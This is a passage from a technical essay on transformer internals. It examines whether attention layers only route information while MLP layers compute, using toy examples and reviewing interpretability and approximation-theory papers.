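# Do attention layers only move information while MLP layers compute?

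## What attention and MLP layers do, and what the claim says

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It processes the tokens through a stack of blocks, from 12 in small models to 96 in the largest version of GPT-3 and more in some later models. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many texts call a feedforward layer.

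A common account gives the two layers separate jobs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that "attention moves information between positions, and MLPs transform each token representation." *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) likewise describes the units of an attention layer as routers between positions, and MLP layers as the place where the model processes the information that arrives. The account matters to people who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals because, if it is right, they can treat attention as only moving information and look for all the interesting computation in the MLPs.

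Part of the claim is true of any standard transformer because of its architecture. The rest is about what trained models do, and it could be false. Telling the two parts apart requires looking at the equations.

### Token positions and the residual stream

A token position is one slot in the input sequence; the text "hot dog" has two. For each position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. It starts as an embedding, which the model looks up for the token and usually combines with information about the token's place in the sequence. Every attention and MLP layer then reads the vector and adds its output to it. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary.

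*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. Researchers call a direction in the stream a feature if it represents a recognisable property of the text, such as "this word is plural". Because the stream has many dimensions, one vector can hold many features at once.

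### What an attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and add up their outputs. To produce its output at position $i$, a head multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position up to and including $i$ by $W_K$ to get a key, and by $W_V$ to get a value. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$, gives a score for that pair of positions. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The resulting weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one; together they form the attention pattern. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$:

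$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

An attention head's query and key matrices make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there.

For example, suppose the text is "hot dog" and a toy residual stream has four slots, named *hot*, *dog*, *hot-so-far* and *food*. The embedding of "hot" is $x_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and that of "dog" is $x_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$. The head's query, key and value are each a single number. The query is the number in the *dog* slot, the key is 1.1 times the number in the *hot* slot, and the value is the number in the *hot* slot. $W_O$ writes twice the averaged value into *hot-so-far*.

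At position 2 the query is 1, and the keys at positions 1 and 2 are 1.1 and 0, so the scores are 1.1 and 0. Since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3 and $e^0$ is 1, the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 1 and 0, so their weighted average is 0.75, and the head adds $(0, 0, 1.5, 0)$ to the residual stream at "dog", which becomes $(0, 1, 1.5, 0)$. Position 1 has nothing before it, so it attends to itself with weight 1, and the head adds $(0, 0, 2, 0)$ there.

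### What an MLP layer computes

An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a nonlinear activation function $f$ to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x_i)$$

A simple choice of $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GeLU is similar but smoother. Each number that comes out of $f$ is the activation of one neuron, and an MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents an existing interpretation of the formula, in which a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing weights are a vector that the layer adds in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. MLP layers hold about two thirds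 of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues.

Suppose the toy model's MLP has a single neuron that adds the *dog* and *hot-so-far* slots, subtracts 2, and applies ReLU. (The formula above leaves out constants like this 2, but one can fold them into $W_{in}$ by giving the residual stream a slot that always equals 1.) At "dog" the sum is $1 + 1.5 - 2 = 0.5$, so the neuron is active. If $W_{out}$ writes four times the activation into the *food* slot, the residual stream at "dog" becomes $(0, 1, 1.5, 2)$. At "hot" the neuron gets $0 + 2 - 2 = 0$ and writes nothing. In a text without "hot", the neuron at "dog" would get $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$, which ReLU turns into zero, so it would also write nothing.

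So the *food* slot fills only when both words are there. No linear map of the *dog* and *hot-so-far* slots could do this, because the effect of the two words together would be the sum of their separate effects. If each word alone adds nothing, both together add nothing.

### The architectural claim

The architectural claim is that only attention carries information between positions in a standard transformer. In the formulas, the head's output at $i$ contains a sum over other positions $j$, while the MLP's output at $i$ depends only on $x_i$. The MLP applies the same weights to each position separately. Normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, also works on one vector at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, write the block as six equations, and vectors from other tokens enter only in the attention equation.

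A model with MLP layers but no attention layers would make the same prediction after "dog" whatever words came before it. It could learn only which tokens tend to follow which.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turn the claim into a theorem. Their interest is practical: they want to know which parts of a prompt a model's output depends on, so that security tools can track untrusted data through it. For a head at position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, they work out how a small change in $x_j$ (after normalisation) changes the head's output:

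$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij}\, W_O\left[\, W_V + \frac{(v_j - \bar v_i)\, q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $v_j$ is the value at $j$, and $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of all the values. Changing $x_j$ changes the value the head reads from $j$, which gives the $W_V$ term. It also changes the key at $j$, and so how strongly $i$ attends to $j$, which gives the other term. In the toy example, the derivative of the *hot-so-far* output at "dog" with respect to the *hot* slot of the first word is about 1.91, of which 1.5 comes through the value and 0.41 through the key.

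Both terms contain the factor $A_{ij}$, so if this weight is zero, a small change at $j$ has no effect at $i$ through that head. Xu and colleagues extend this to all layers by induction and show that the derivative is exactly zero where no chain of attention leads from one position to another. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The theorem concerns small changes, and it does not justify treating attention weights as a measure of influence. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a position a weight of about two billionths, yet a larger change to that position's content flips the model's output, because the content also determines the position's key. They also point out that a head can put nearly all its weight on a position and transmit nothing if its OV matrix is zero.

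The word "standard" also limits the claim, because some newer models are hybrids that replace some of their attention layers with state-space layers. A state-space layer, such as one of the Mamba2 design, also carries information between positions. It keeps a running state that it updates at each position while older contents fade. A token can affect later ones by adding to the state or by changing how fast the state fades, which alters what earlier tokens pass on. In a hybrid, the architectural claim has to cover both attention and state-space layers.

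### The functional claim

The functional claim, that attention only carries information and MLPs do all the transforming, is much stronger. It does not follow from the architecture, because attention can be the only kind of layer that links positions and still do other things.

Testing the claim requires definitions of routing and computation. Routing means determining which positions' information reaches which position, and how strongly. (In mixture-of-experts models, "routing" has a different meaning: a small network chooses which of several MLPs runs at a given position, and nothing moves between positions.) Computation means producing a vector from which a later layer can pick up, with a simple linear readout, something it could not have picked up that way from the vector or vectors being read. This does not add information in the strict mathematical sense, because a layer's output is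 a function of its inputs. In the toy model, *food* meets this definition of computation.

Statements of the common account often switch between the two claims, and sometimes they include the exception. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates its one-line summary with a head that attends from a query to the examples in the prompt that resemble it. To find those examples, the head has to compare them with the query, so it does more than move information. Beckmann and Queloz note in a footnote that the query-key product and the softmax make attention nonlinear, and that this gives it a selectivity like that of the activation functions in MLPs.

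It helps, then, to separate the ways in which a transformer can change information.

One is linear re-mapping by the OV circuit, which can alter what a head reads before delivering it. In the toy example, the head doubles the content of the *hot* slot and writes it to *hot-so-far*. A general matrix $W_O W_V$ can rotate a vector, flip its sign, merge two features or drop most of them. Some dropping is unavoidable, because values usually have only 64 or 128 dimensions. Whether this counts as computation is partly a matter of definition. A later layer could have applied the same matrix itself if it could read the source position. But after the head has run, a given direction may hold something quite different from what it held before.

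The QK circuit, by contrast, compares two positions. It multiplies numbers from one vector by numbers from another to get a score, so the score depends on both vectors and is not contained in either one. If "stove" replaces "dog" in the example, the query is 0 because "stove" has a zero in the *dog* slot. Both scores are then 0, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the head writes 1.0 into *hot-so-far* instead of 1.5. The amount written depends on both words, even though the MLP has not yet run.

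A head's only nonlinearity is in how it computes its attention pattern. If the vector for "hot" doubles while the weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25, the output at "dog" doubles from 1.5 to 3.0. If the weights can respond, the score for "hot" rises to 2.2, its weight to 0.90 and the output to 3.6. Elhage and colleagues use this in a thought experiment where they run a model once to record its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. Setting normalisation aside, a model made only of attention layers then becomes a linear function of its input tokens. This makes the model easier to analyse, but it doesn't explain what produced the attention patterns.

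An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. Freezing attention does not make the MLP linear, because its activation function is nonlinear. By the middle of the stack, though, the vector at a position holds information that attention has gathered from much of the preceding text, and the MLP can combine any of it.

### Ablation and activation patching

Most of the experimental evidence on the functional claim comes from interventions on a running model. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with a neutral value, such as zeros or its average output over many texts, and measures how much the prediction changes. In activation patching, the replacement is the output that the same component produced on a different text. Suppose the toy model runs on "hot dog" and on "cold dog", where "cold" has zeros in all four slots. Copying the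 head's output at "dog" from the "cold" run into the "hot" run lowers *hot-so-far* from 1.5 to 0. The neuron then stays inactive and *food* drops from 2 to 0, which shows that the head's output affected the result.

Both methods can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros or random noise may push later layers into states that never occur in normal use, which can undermine any conclusion about the component. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair, which makes the missing component look less important than it is. And a large effect shows only that something passed through a component, not whether the component moved it or computed it. In the toy model, patching the MLP's output takes *food* from 2 to 0, exactly as patching the head's does.

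*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model assembles a word from two tokens, using 6,254 pairs of words that share their first token. Attention at the second token therefore has almost the same information to retrieve in both words, and its outputs in layer 1 are nearly parallel (an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction). Patching that attention output closes only 1% of the gap between successful and failed assembly, whereas patching the MLP output of the same layer closes 53%. The study concludes that attention transmits information from the other position and the MLP combines it with the local token. That is a fair reading for this task, though close to half of the gap remains after the MLP patch. The 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pairs give attention little reason to produce different outputs. It shows that attention did not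 distinguish these words, but a head that computes something on other inputs would have produced the same figure.

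## Where the division of labour came from

The common account comes mostly from four papers published between 2017 and 2021. None of them fully states the claim that attention layers only move information while MLP layers compute, and one contains a proof in which attention must do a lot of computing.

### The original transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Many earlier translation models read a sentence one word at a time, so information from the first word had to pass through every step in between to reach the last. An attention layer links any two positions in a single step. The paper gives this as one reason for building the model around attention, since short paths make it easier to learn how distant words depend on each other.

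Vaswani and colleagues describe the MLP in one short passage, as a network that the model applies "to each position separately and identically". They add that one could also see it as two convolutions of width 1, which are filters that slide along the text and cover one position at a time. The MLP's separate processing of each position is half of the architectural claim, and it holds by definition. They do not explain what the MLP is for.

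"Attention Is All You Need" describes attention as doing more than moving information. It defines self-attention as relating positions "in order to compute a representation of the sequence", and it reports that many heads in the trained models seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

### A proof with different roles for the two layers

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, asked which functions a transformer can represent and what each type of layer contributes. They proved that for any continuous function on a bounded set of sequences of a given length, some transformer with information about position approximates it as closely as one likes. Two very small heads per attention layer and four neurons per MLP layer are enough, but the transformer may need an enormous number of layers.

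The proof is difficult because an MLP works on one position at a time. In "I am happy" and "I am Bob", the word "I" starts out as the same vector. If the correct outputs at "I" differ, something must first make the two vectors different. Yun and colleagues therefore define a contextual mapping, which gives each token a number that no other token has, in the same sequence or any other. Averaging the tokens would not achieve this, since two different sentences can have the same average.

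Their construction starts with MLP layers that round every input to a grid with spacing $\delta$. Attention layers then compute the contextual mapping, and further MLP layers act as a lookup table from each unique number to the required output. (A real transformer alternates the two types of layer, but a layer can add zero to the residual stream, so the construction can use many of one type in a row.)

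The attention stage is easiest to follow with two-token sequences, one number per token and $\delta = 1/4$. Suppose the possible tokens A, B and C have the values 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Each attention layer handles one grid value, from lowest to highest, and raises any token with that value by four times the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in the sequence.

In the sequence A B, A rises by $4 \times (0.25 - 0) = 1$, to 1. Then B rises by $4 \times (1 - 0.25) = 3$, to 3.25. In the sequence A C, the same procedure gives 2 and 6.5. A final attention layer adds 64 times the largest number in the sequence to every token, which gives 209 and 211.25 for A B, and 418 and 422.5 for A C. A is now 209 next to B and 418 next to C, so an MLP can treat the two cases differently.

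Each raising step takes two heads. One head attends to the largest number in the sequence if the current token is above a threshold, and to the smallest otherwise. The other does the same with a slightly higher threshold, and the layer subtracts its output from that of the first. For a token between the thresholds the result is the largest number minus the smallest; for all other tokens the two heads cancel out. (The proof first uses a version of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, and then approximates it with softmax.)

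These heads compute the largest number minus the smallest, which no linear function of the tokens can do, by selecting which tokens to attend to. The proof does divide the labour, but differently from the functional claim. Attention identifies each token's context, and the MLP assigns an output to that context. Yun and colleagues write that attention layers "compute" contextual maps.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Yun and colleagues doubted that real transformers, whose depth is fixed, could implement a contextual mapping exactly. They also trained versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, replacing some of the attention layers closest to the input with convolutions. Convolutions mix neighbouring positions using weights that do not depend on the text. Replacing one or two attention layers improved performance, and replacing more made it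 worse. They took this as a sign that transformers do more than compute contextual mappings. That inference is rather loose, because by their own account the convolutions do not compute full contextual mappings either.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The usual description of what MLPs do comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A key-value memory is a list of pairs of vectors. Given an input $x$, it takes the dot product of $x$ with every key, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the values. An MLP layer does almost the same thing. Write $k_i$ for the incoming weights of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ for its outgoing weights. Then

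$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The only difference is that $f$ is a function such as ReLU, so the weights need not sum to one. In the "hot dog" model, the single neuron's key matches the combination of *dog* and *hot-so-far*, and its value fills the *food* slot.

This formula also describes an attention head that reads from a fixed list of learned vectors instead of from the text. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) had already used this resemblance to merge the two layers, by adding learned keys and values to the ones that attention gets from the text and dropping the separate MLP. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the idea back to Vaswani and colleagues, so it began as an observation that the two layers are similar and was later used to give MLPs a separate role.

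To find out what the memories contain, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, which Baevski and Auli had trained on Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer has 4,096 neurons, which gives 65,536 keys in all, and they sampled ten keys from each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). They showed the 25 prefixes with the highest activation to a graduate student in natural language processing, who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them.

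The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. For example, one key in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning were more common from layer 10 upwards, where one key responded to text about television shows regardless of its last word. In a test on 1,600 keys, deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

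This is good evidence that MLP neurons detect patterns, but weaker evidence about what a neuron does most of the time, because the top 25 prefixes from a corpus of over 100 million tokens are extreme cases. A neuron that responds to three or four patterns also doesn't cleanly detect any one of them.

The results for the values were more modest. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to find the token it favoured most, then compared that token with the word that followed the key's top prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the rate of agreement climbed from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing with a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, but it still leaves more than 96% of the values without a match.

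The test is strict because it allows only one correct word per value. Geva and colleagues therefore also took the 100 values with the most confident predictions, nearly all from the upper layers, and checked the top 50 prefixes of each value's key. For 46 of the 100, the predicted word followed at least one of those prefixes. In one of the best cases, a value in layer 15, the top prediction was "part", which came next after 92% of its key's top prefixes, including one that ended "owing in large".

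The layer usually combines many entries from its "memory" instead of looking up one and returning it. On 4,000 prefixes from outside the training text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were typically active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the whole layer's output was not the top token for any single value. Adding that output to the residual stream usually left the model's top candidate for the next word unchanged. When the top candidate did change, it rarely became the MLP's top candidate. More often it became a third word, a compromise between the two predictions.

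Researchers still use the key-value reading, with some caution. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of the MLP layer. Its title compares the layer's own neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's vectors into features.

Geva and colleagues did not examine attention, which is the main limitation of their study for the functional claim. A neuron that responds to text about television shows depends on information from earlier words, which attention must have brought. Their measurements don't show whether attention moved that information unchanged or computed something new from it first. They did suspect that attention did more than move information. They argued that if the model only looked up values and added them, all its layers should represent words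 in the same way, but the lower layers seemed to use a different format. They suggested that the interplay between MLPs and attention might explain this.

### Attention heads as movers of information

The other half of the account has its best-known source in Elhage and colleagues, who write that "the fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." They support this with an argument about the algebra of a head. Think of the residual stream as a table $x$ with one row per position. A head's attention pattern $A$ combines rows with each other, and its OV matrix $W_O W_V$ changes the contents of each row in the same way. In their notation,

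$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$$

where the symbol $\otimes$ indicates that the two matrices act on different sides of the table. The order makes no difference. In the "hot dog" example, one can average the *hot* slots with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and then double the result, or double first and then average, and either way the head writes 1.5.

Where a head reads from is therefore "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes it. Changing the sign of $W_O$ in the example would leave the attention weights at 0.75 and 0.25, but the head would write −1.5. Changing the query and key weights could make the head read from another word, but it would still double the value it read from the *hot* slot.

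However, this separability does not imply that a head leaves information unchanged, because the equation holds for any OV matrix, whether the head copies what it reads or turns it into something else. Some heads do not seem to move information at all. They attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so they write back roughly the negative of part of what they read. Elhage and colleagues, who mention these heads, suggest that they may delete information to free up space in the residual stream.

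The argument also takes the attention pattern as given, so it leaves open how much computation goes into producing that pattern. Elhage and colleagues developed their analysis mostly on toy models without MLP layers, so they could not observe how the two types of layer divide computation between them.

### The wording in recent surveys

Surveys have since combined the accounts of attention and MLPs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write that heads "primarily manage information routing and the resolution of contextual dependencies", citing Elhage and colleagues among others. They call the MLP a "position-wise feature transformer" and, citing Geva and colleagues, add that researchers "often" think of it as a key-value memory. A few lines earlier, they explain that the OV circuit transforms the vector that a head reads.

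Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use similar hedges in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that attention modules "primarily route, aggregate, and compose information across token positions", whereas MLPs "often perform feature transformation and factual knowledge retrieval". For the MLP claim, they cite Geva and colleagues (Mor Geva is also a senior advisor on the survey) and 2022 experiments in which Meng and colleagues traced factual recall. Composing information already goes beyond routing it. But the survey's next sentence refers to "this functional separation" without a hedge, and gives it as a reason why researchers can analyse routing, transformation and storage more locally.

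The surveys use "primarily" and "often" to avoid the strict functional claim, which a single computing head would refute. They claim instead that attention mostly routes information. This is more plausible, but supporting it requires measuring how much of a trained model's computation happens in each type of layer, which none of the four original papers did. A reader also cannot tell from the hedges whether the exceptions are rare or make up a third of what attention does. Beckmann and Queloz's 2025 review is more specific, because its footnote on the nonlinearity of attention at least identifies where an exception would come from.

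Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the division differently, with MLP layers processing information within a position and attention layers that "conditionally move and process information between context positions". This keeps only the architectural claim that MLP layers work within positions and attention layers work across them. Like Elhage and colleagues' paper, theirs came from Anthropic, and Chris Olah co-wrote both. Their wording reflects a problem with their earlier method for explaining a model's outputs, which treated attention patterns as fixed. On many prompts, that method missed the crux of the computation, which was why a head attended where it did.

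Vaswani and colleagues' definition is enough to support the architectural claim, which Yun and colleagues' proof and Elhage and colleagues' equation both assume. For the functional claim, the surveys rely on Elhage and colleagues for attention and on Geva and colleagues for MLPs. Neither group compared the two kinds of layer. Geva and colleagues analysed only the MLP layers of their model, and Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with models that had no MLP layers.

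## What the mathematics lets each part do

Attention layers can, at least in theory, do an MLP's job. Several proofs since 2023 construct attention layers that compute what MLPs compute, and others work out how many heads, dimensions or layers this takes. So the claim that attention only moves information while MLPs compute doesn't follow from the architecture, and testing it requires experiments. The proofs cover what some choice of weights could do, which may be far from what training produces.

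### An attention head that acts as an MLP neuron

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) shows how to build an MLP neuron out of an attention head. A neuron with incoming weights $k$, outgoing weights $v$ and activation function $f$ computes $z = k \cdot x$ from the vector $x$ at a given position, then adds $f(z)\,v$ to the residual stream. To make a head do the same, Huben and Morris add a position to the sequence, a "bias token" whose vector is constant, and restrict the head to attending only to the current position and the bias token.

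The head's query is $z$. Its key is 0 at the current position and −1 at the bias token, so the scores are 0 and $-z$. The softmax turns these into the weights

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \sigma(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{-z}}{e^{0}+e^{-z}} = \sigma(-z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The head's value is $z$ at the current position and 0 at the bias token. The weighted average is therefore $z\,\sigma(z)$, and the output matrix multiplies it by $v$.

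The function $z\,\sigma(z)$ is SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that some models use as their activation function. For $z = 2$, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the head outputs $0.881 \times 2 = 1.76$. For $z = -2$, the weights swap, and the output is −0.24. ReLU would give 2 and 0. The rescaled function $\mathrm{SiLU}(cz)/c$ differs from ReLU by at most $0.28/c$, so a larger $c$ brings it closer to ReLU. With $c = 1.702$, the rescaled function matches GeLU to within about 0.02.

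Such a head could replace the neuron in the "hot dog" model. At "dog", the neuron's input was 0.5, and ReLU left it unchanged. With $c = 10$, the head outputs 0.497, so the *food* slot gets 1.99 rather than 2. In a text without "hot", the neuron's input was −1, and the head outputs about −0.00005, which is close enough to zero.

This head moves no information between positions. The bias token has a value of zero, so it affects the output only by taking attention weight away from the current position. The head's output is therefore a nonlinear function of the current position's vector alone. Under the functional claim, only MLPs compute such functions.

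Huben and Morris prove that an MLP layer with SiLU activations equals a sum of such heads, one per neuron, and that these heads can replace every MLP in a transformer. The theorem covers the plain two-matrix MLP, not the gated versions that many recent models use. It also assumes that normalisation does not change the extra slot that marks the bias token.

In a converted model, all the nonlinear computation the MLPs used to do happens in the attention patterns. Freezing those patterns, as Elhage and colleagues do in their thought experiment, would therefore leave it unexplained.

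Converting GPT-3's MLP layers into attention heads would add 49,152 heads with one dimension each to every layer, which already has 96 heads with 128 dimensions each. Huben and Morris point out that GPT-3's MLP layers are about 500 times as large as its attention layers when measured in heads rather than parameters. They expect the converted model to run more slowly because it replaces large matrix multiplications with many small ones and computes scores that the mask then discards.

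The mask is also unusual because it hides all the earlier positions that a head can normally read. One can imitate this mask with ordinary attention by giving every position its own slot in the residual stream and adding a huge number to the scores of permitted pairs. For GPT-2, this requires 1,024 extra slots and, by Huben and Morris's estimate, a number above one billion. They warn that a model with such weights would train badly.

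### Why pure attention can still collapse

An earlier theorem seems to suggest the opposite. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, with no MLPs or skip connections. Without skip connections, each layer replaces the residual stream instead of adding to it. They proved that the vectors at all positions can then become identical extremely fast as layers are added. When this happens, the matrix with one row per position has rank one, and the vectors no longer distinguish the tokens.

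The reason is that attention averages. If two positions have similar vectors, they also have similar queries, so they attend to the same places and receive similar averages. The next layer starts from vectors that are more alike and makes them more alike still. Let $r$ measure how far the rows of the table are from being identical. In a network with $H$ heads per layer, one layer reduces $r$ to at most

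$$\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; r^3$$

where $\beta$ is a bound on the size of the weights. Suppose the fraction equals 1 and $r$ starts at 0.5. After one layer $r$ is at most 0.125, after two layers 0.002, and after three about 7 billionths. If the weights or the initial differences are large, the bound guarantees nothing, though Dong and colleagues saw collapse in practice well outside the range that their theorem covers.

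MLPs can slow this down. In the bound, an MLP multiplies the fraction by a number that reflects how much the MLP can stretch the differences between its inputs. Skip connections have a stronger effect, because they always leave one path on which the original vectors pass through every layer unchanged. Normalisation does not help.

Dong and colleagues tested trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models on 32 passages from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, all three models collapsed quickly, even with their MLPs in place. They caution that this test understates what MLPs can do, because the MLPs were trained on inputs that included the skip connection. In a one-layer toy model trained to trace two arcs of a circle, adding either MLPs or skip connections stopped the collapse or slowed it drastically.

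Dong and colleagues' theorem applies to networks without MLPs or skip connections, and by their own analysis the skip connections are the crucial component. The theorem therefore does not show that attention needs MLPs, although the paper's title suggests this. Huben and Morris remove only the MLPs, so the two results are compatible.

Huben and Morris also explain why their construction needs skip connections. Their heads write zero at the bias token, and the skip connection adds that zero to the token's vector, leaving it unchanged. Without the skip connection, zero would replace the vector after the first layer, every score in the next converted layer would be zero, and the heads could no longer compute the sigmoid.

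### Storing facts in either layer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) found in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that attention can hold about as many facts per parameter as an MLP. This matters for the other half of the common account, which is that MLP layers act as memories.

The simplest memory they consider is one matrix, with no nonlinearity. Suppose each input item $a$ has a random embedding $e_a$ of length 1, and the matrix should map it to the vector $u_{f(a)}$ of its own answer. One can set

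$$W = \sum_a u_{f(a)}\, e_a^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by $e_a$ gives $u_{f(a)}$ plus noise from the other items. The noise stays small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the correct answer still gets the highest score. A matrix with $d^2$ entries can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. It could store only $d$ pairs if the embeddings were exactly perpendicular. An MLP with $m$ neurons has $2md$ parameters and can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to $md$.

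Nichani and colleagues designed a task for a full transformer layer in which a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", appear among random noise tokens, and the model has to output the answer. They describe two solutions, and in both, the QK circuits make the heads attend to the subject and relation and ignore the noise.

In the solution with an MLP, the heads copy the two embeddings unchanged to the last position, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer, which fits the common account exactly. In the attention-only solution, the OV circuits store the facts. When a head attends to "France", it writes the sum of all answers that involve France, such as Paris and the name of the president. When a head attends to "capital", it writes the sum of all capitals. Paris is in both sums, so it gets a score of about 2, while Rome and the president's name get about 1.

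The heads in this solution apply only linear maps to what they read, so they store facts without using the nonlinearity in attention. The method assumes that different relations have different sets of answers, and that the embeddings have at least about as many dimensions as there are relations, or possible answers to one relation.

Nichani and colleagues proved that either solution can reach 100% accuracy if the number of parameters in the relevant layer grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. A counting argument shows that no model could do this with far fewer parameters. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a simpler MLP construction for a similar task, but it uses perpendicular embeddings and needs three neurons for each subject-answer pair.

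They also trained one-layer models of many shapes. The number of facts a model could store with 99% accuracy grew linearly with its total number of parameters, whichever layer held them. On a set of 1,024 facts, models could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters, or the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100%. The only limit was that every model needed enough attention to find the subject and the relation among the noise.

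### Approximating any function with attention alone

The universality proof by Yun and colleagues used MLPs to assign outputs. Two 2025 papers did without them. One of them, *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* by Hu, Liu and colleagues, proved that two attention layers and some linear maps can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded set of inputs.

The proof uses attention as a lookup table. Suppose a head should output a number $z$ clipped to the range from 0 to 1, a kind of two-sided ReLU. The proof places "anchors" at regular intervals, here at 0, 0.5 and 1, and gives each anchor $L$ the score $2zL - L^2$, up to a scaling factor, which is highest for the anchor closest to $z$. For $z = 0.6$, the three scores are 0, 0.35 and 0.2, so a sharp softmax puts nearly all its weight on the middle anchor, and the head outputs about 0.5. For $z = 5$, the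 scores are 0, 4.75 and 9, and the head outputs about 1. More anchors make the approximation finer. Networks of ReLU neurons can approximate any continuous function, so attention that approximates such neurons can too.

*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the network to one attention layer with a single head. The head's scores are several linear functions of the input, and the softmax picks the largest. This divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each function, and the head outputs a stored value for each region.

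"Attention alone" overstates both results, because the proofs use linear maps unlike those in a standard transformer, which act on one position at a time. Hu and colleagues use a linear map to add extra positions that hold the anchors. In the single-head proof, the linear layer before attention can itself mix positions, so part of what is attributed to attention happens in that layer. The constructions can also be enormous. One step of the two-layer proof uses at least as many heads as there are points on a grid over all possible inputs. For ten tokens with ten dimensions each, even two grid values per dimension give $2^{100}$ points.

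Later work determined exactly how many heads attention needs, at least for simple functions. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) studied one attention layer that reads a string of bits and outputs one bit. They proved that $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits (whether the number of ones is odd) but not of $k + 1$ bits, even with larger embeddings or more precise arithmetic.

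The case of one head and two bits shows why. The head's output is a sum of weighted values divided by a positive total, so its sign depends only on the sum. Call the sum $s$. Each term in it depends on at most one bit, which means that

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

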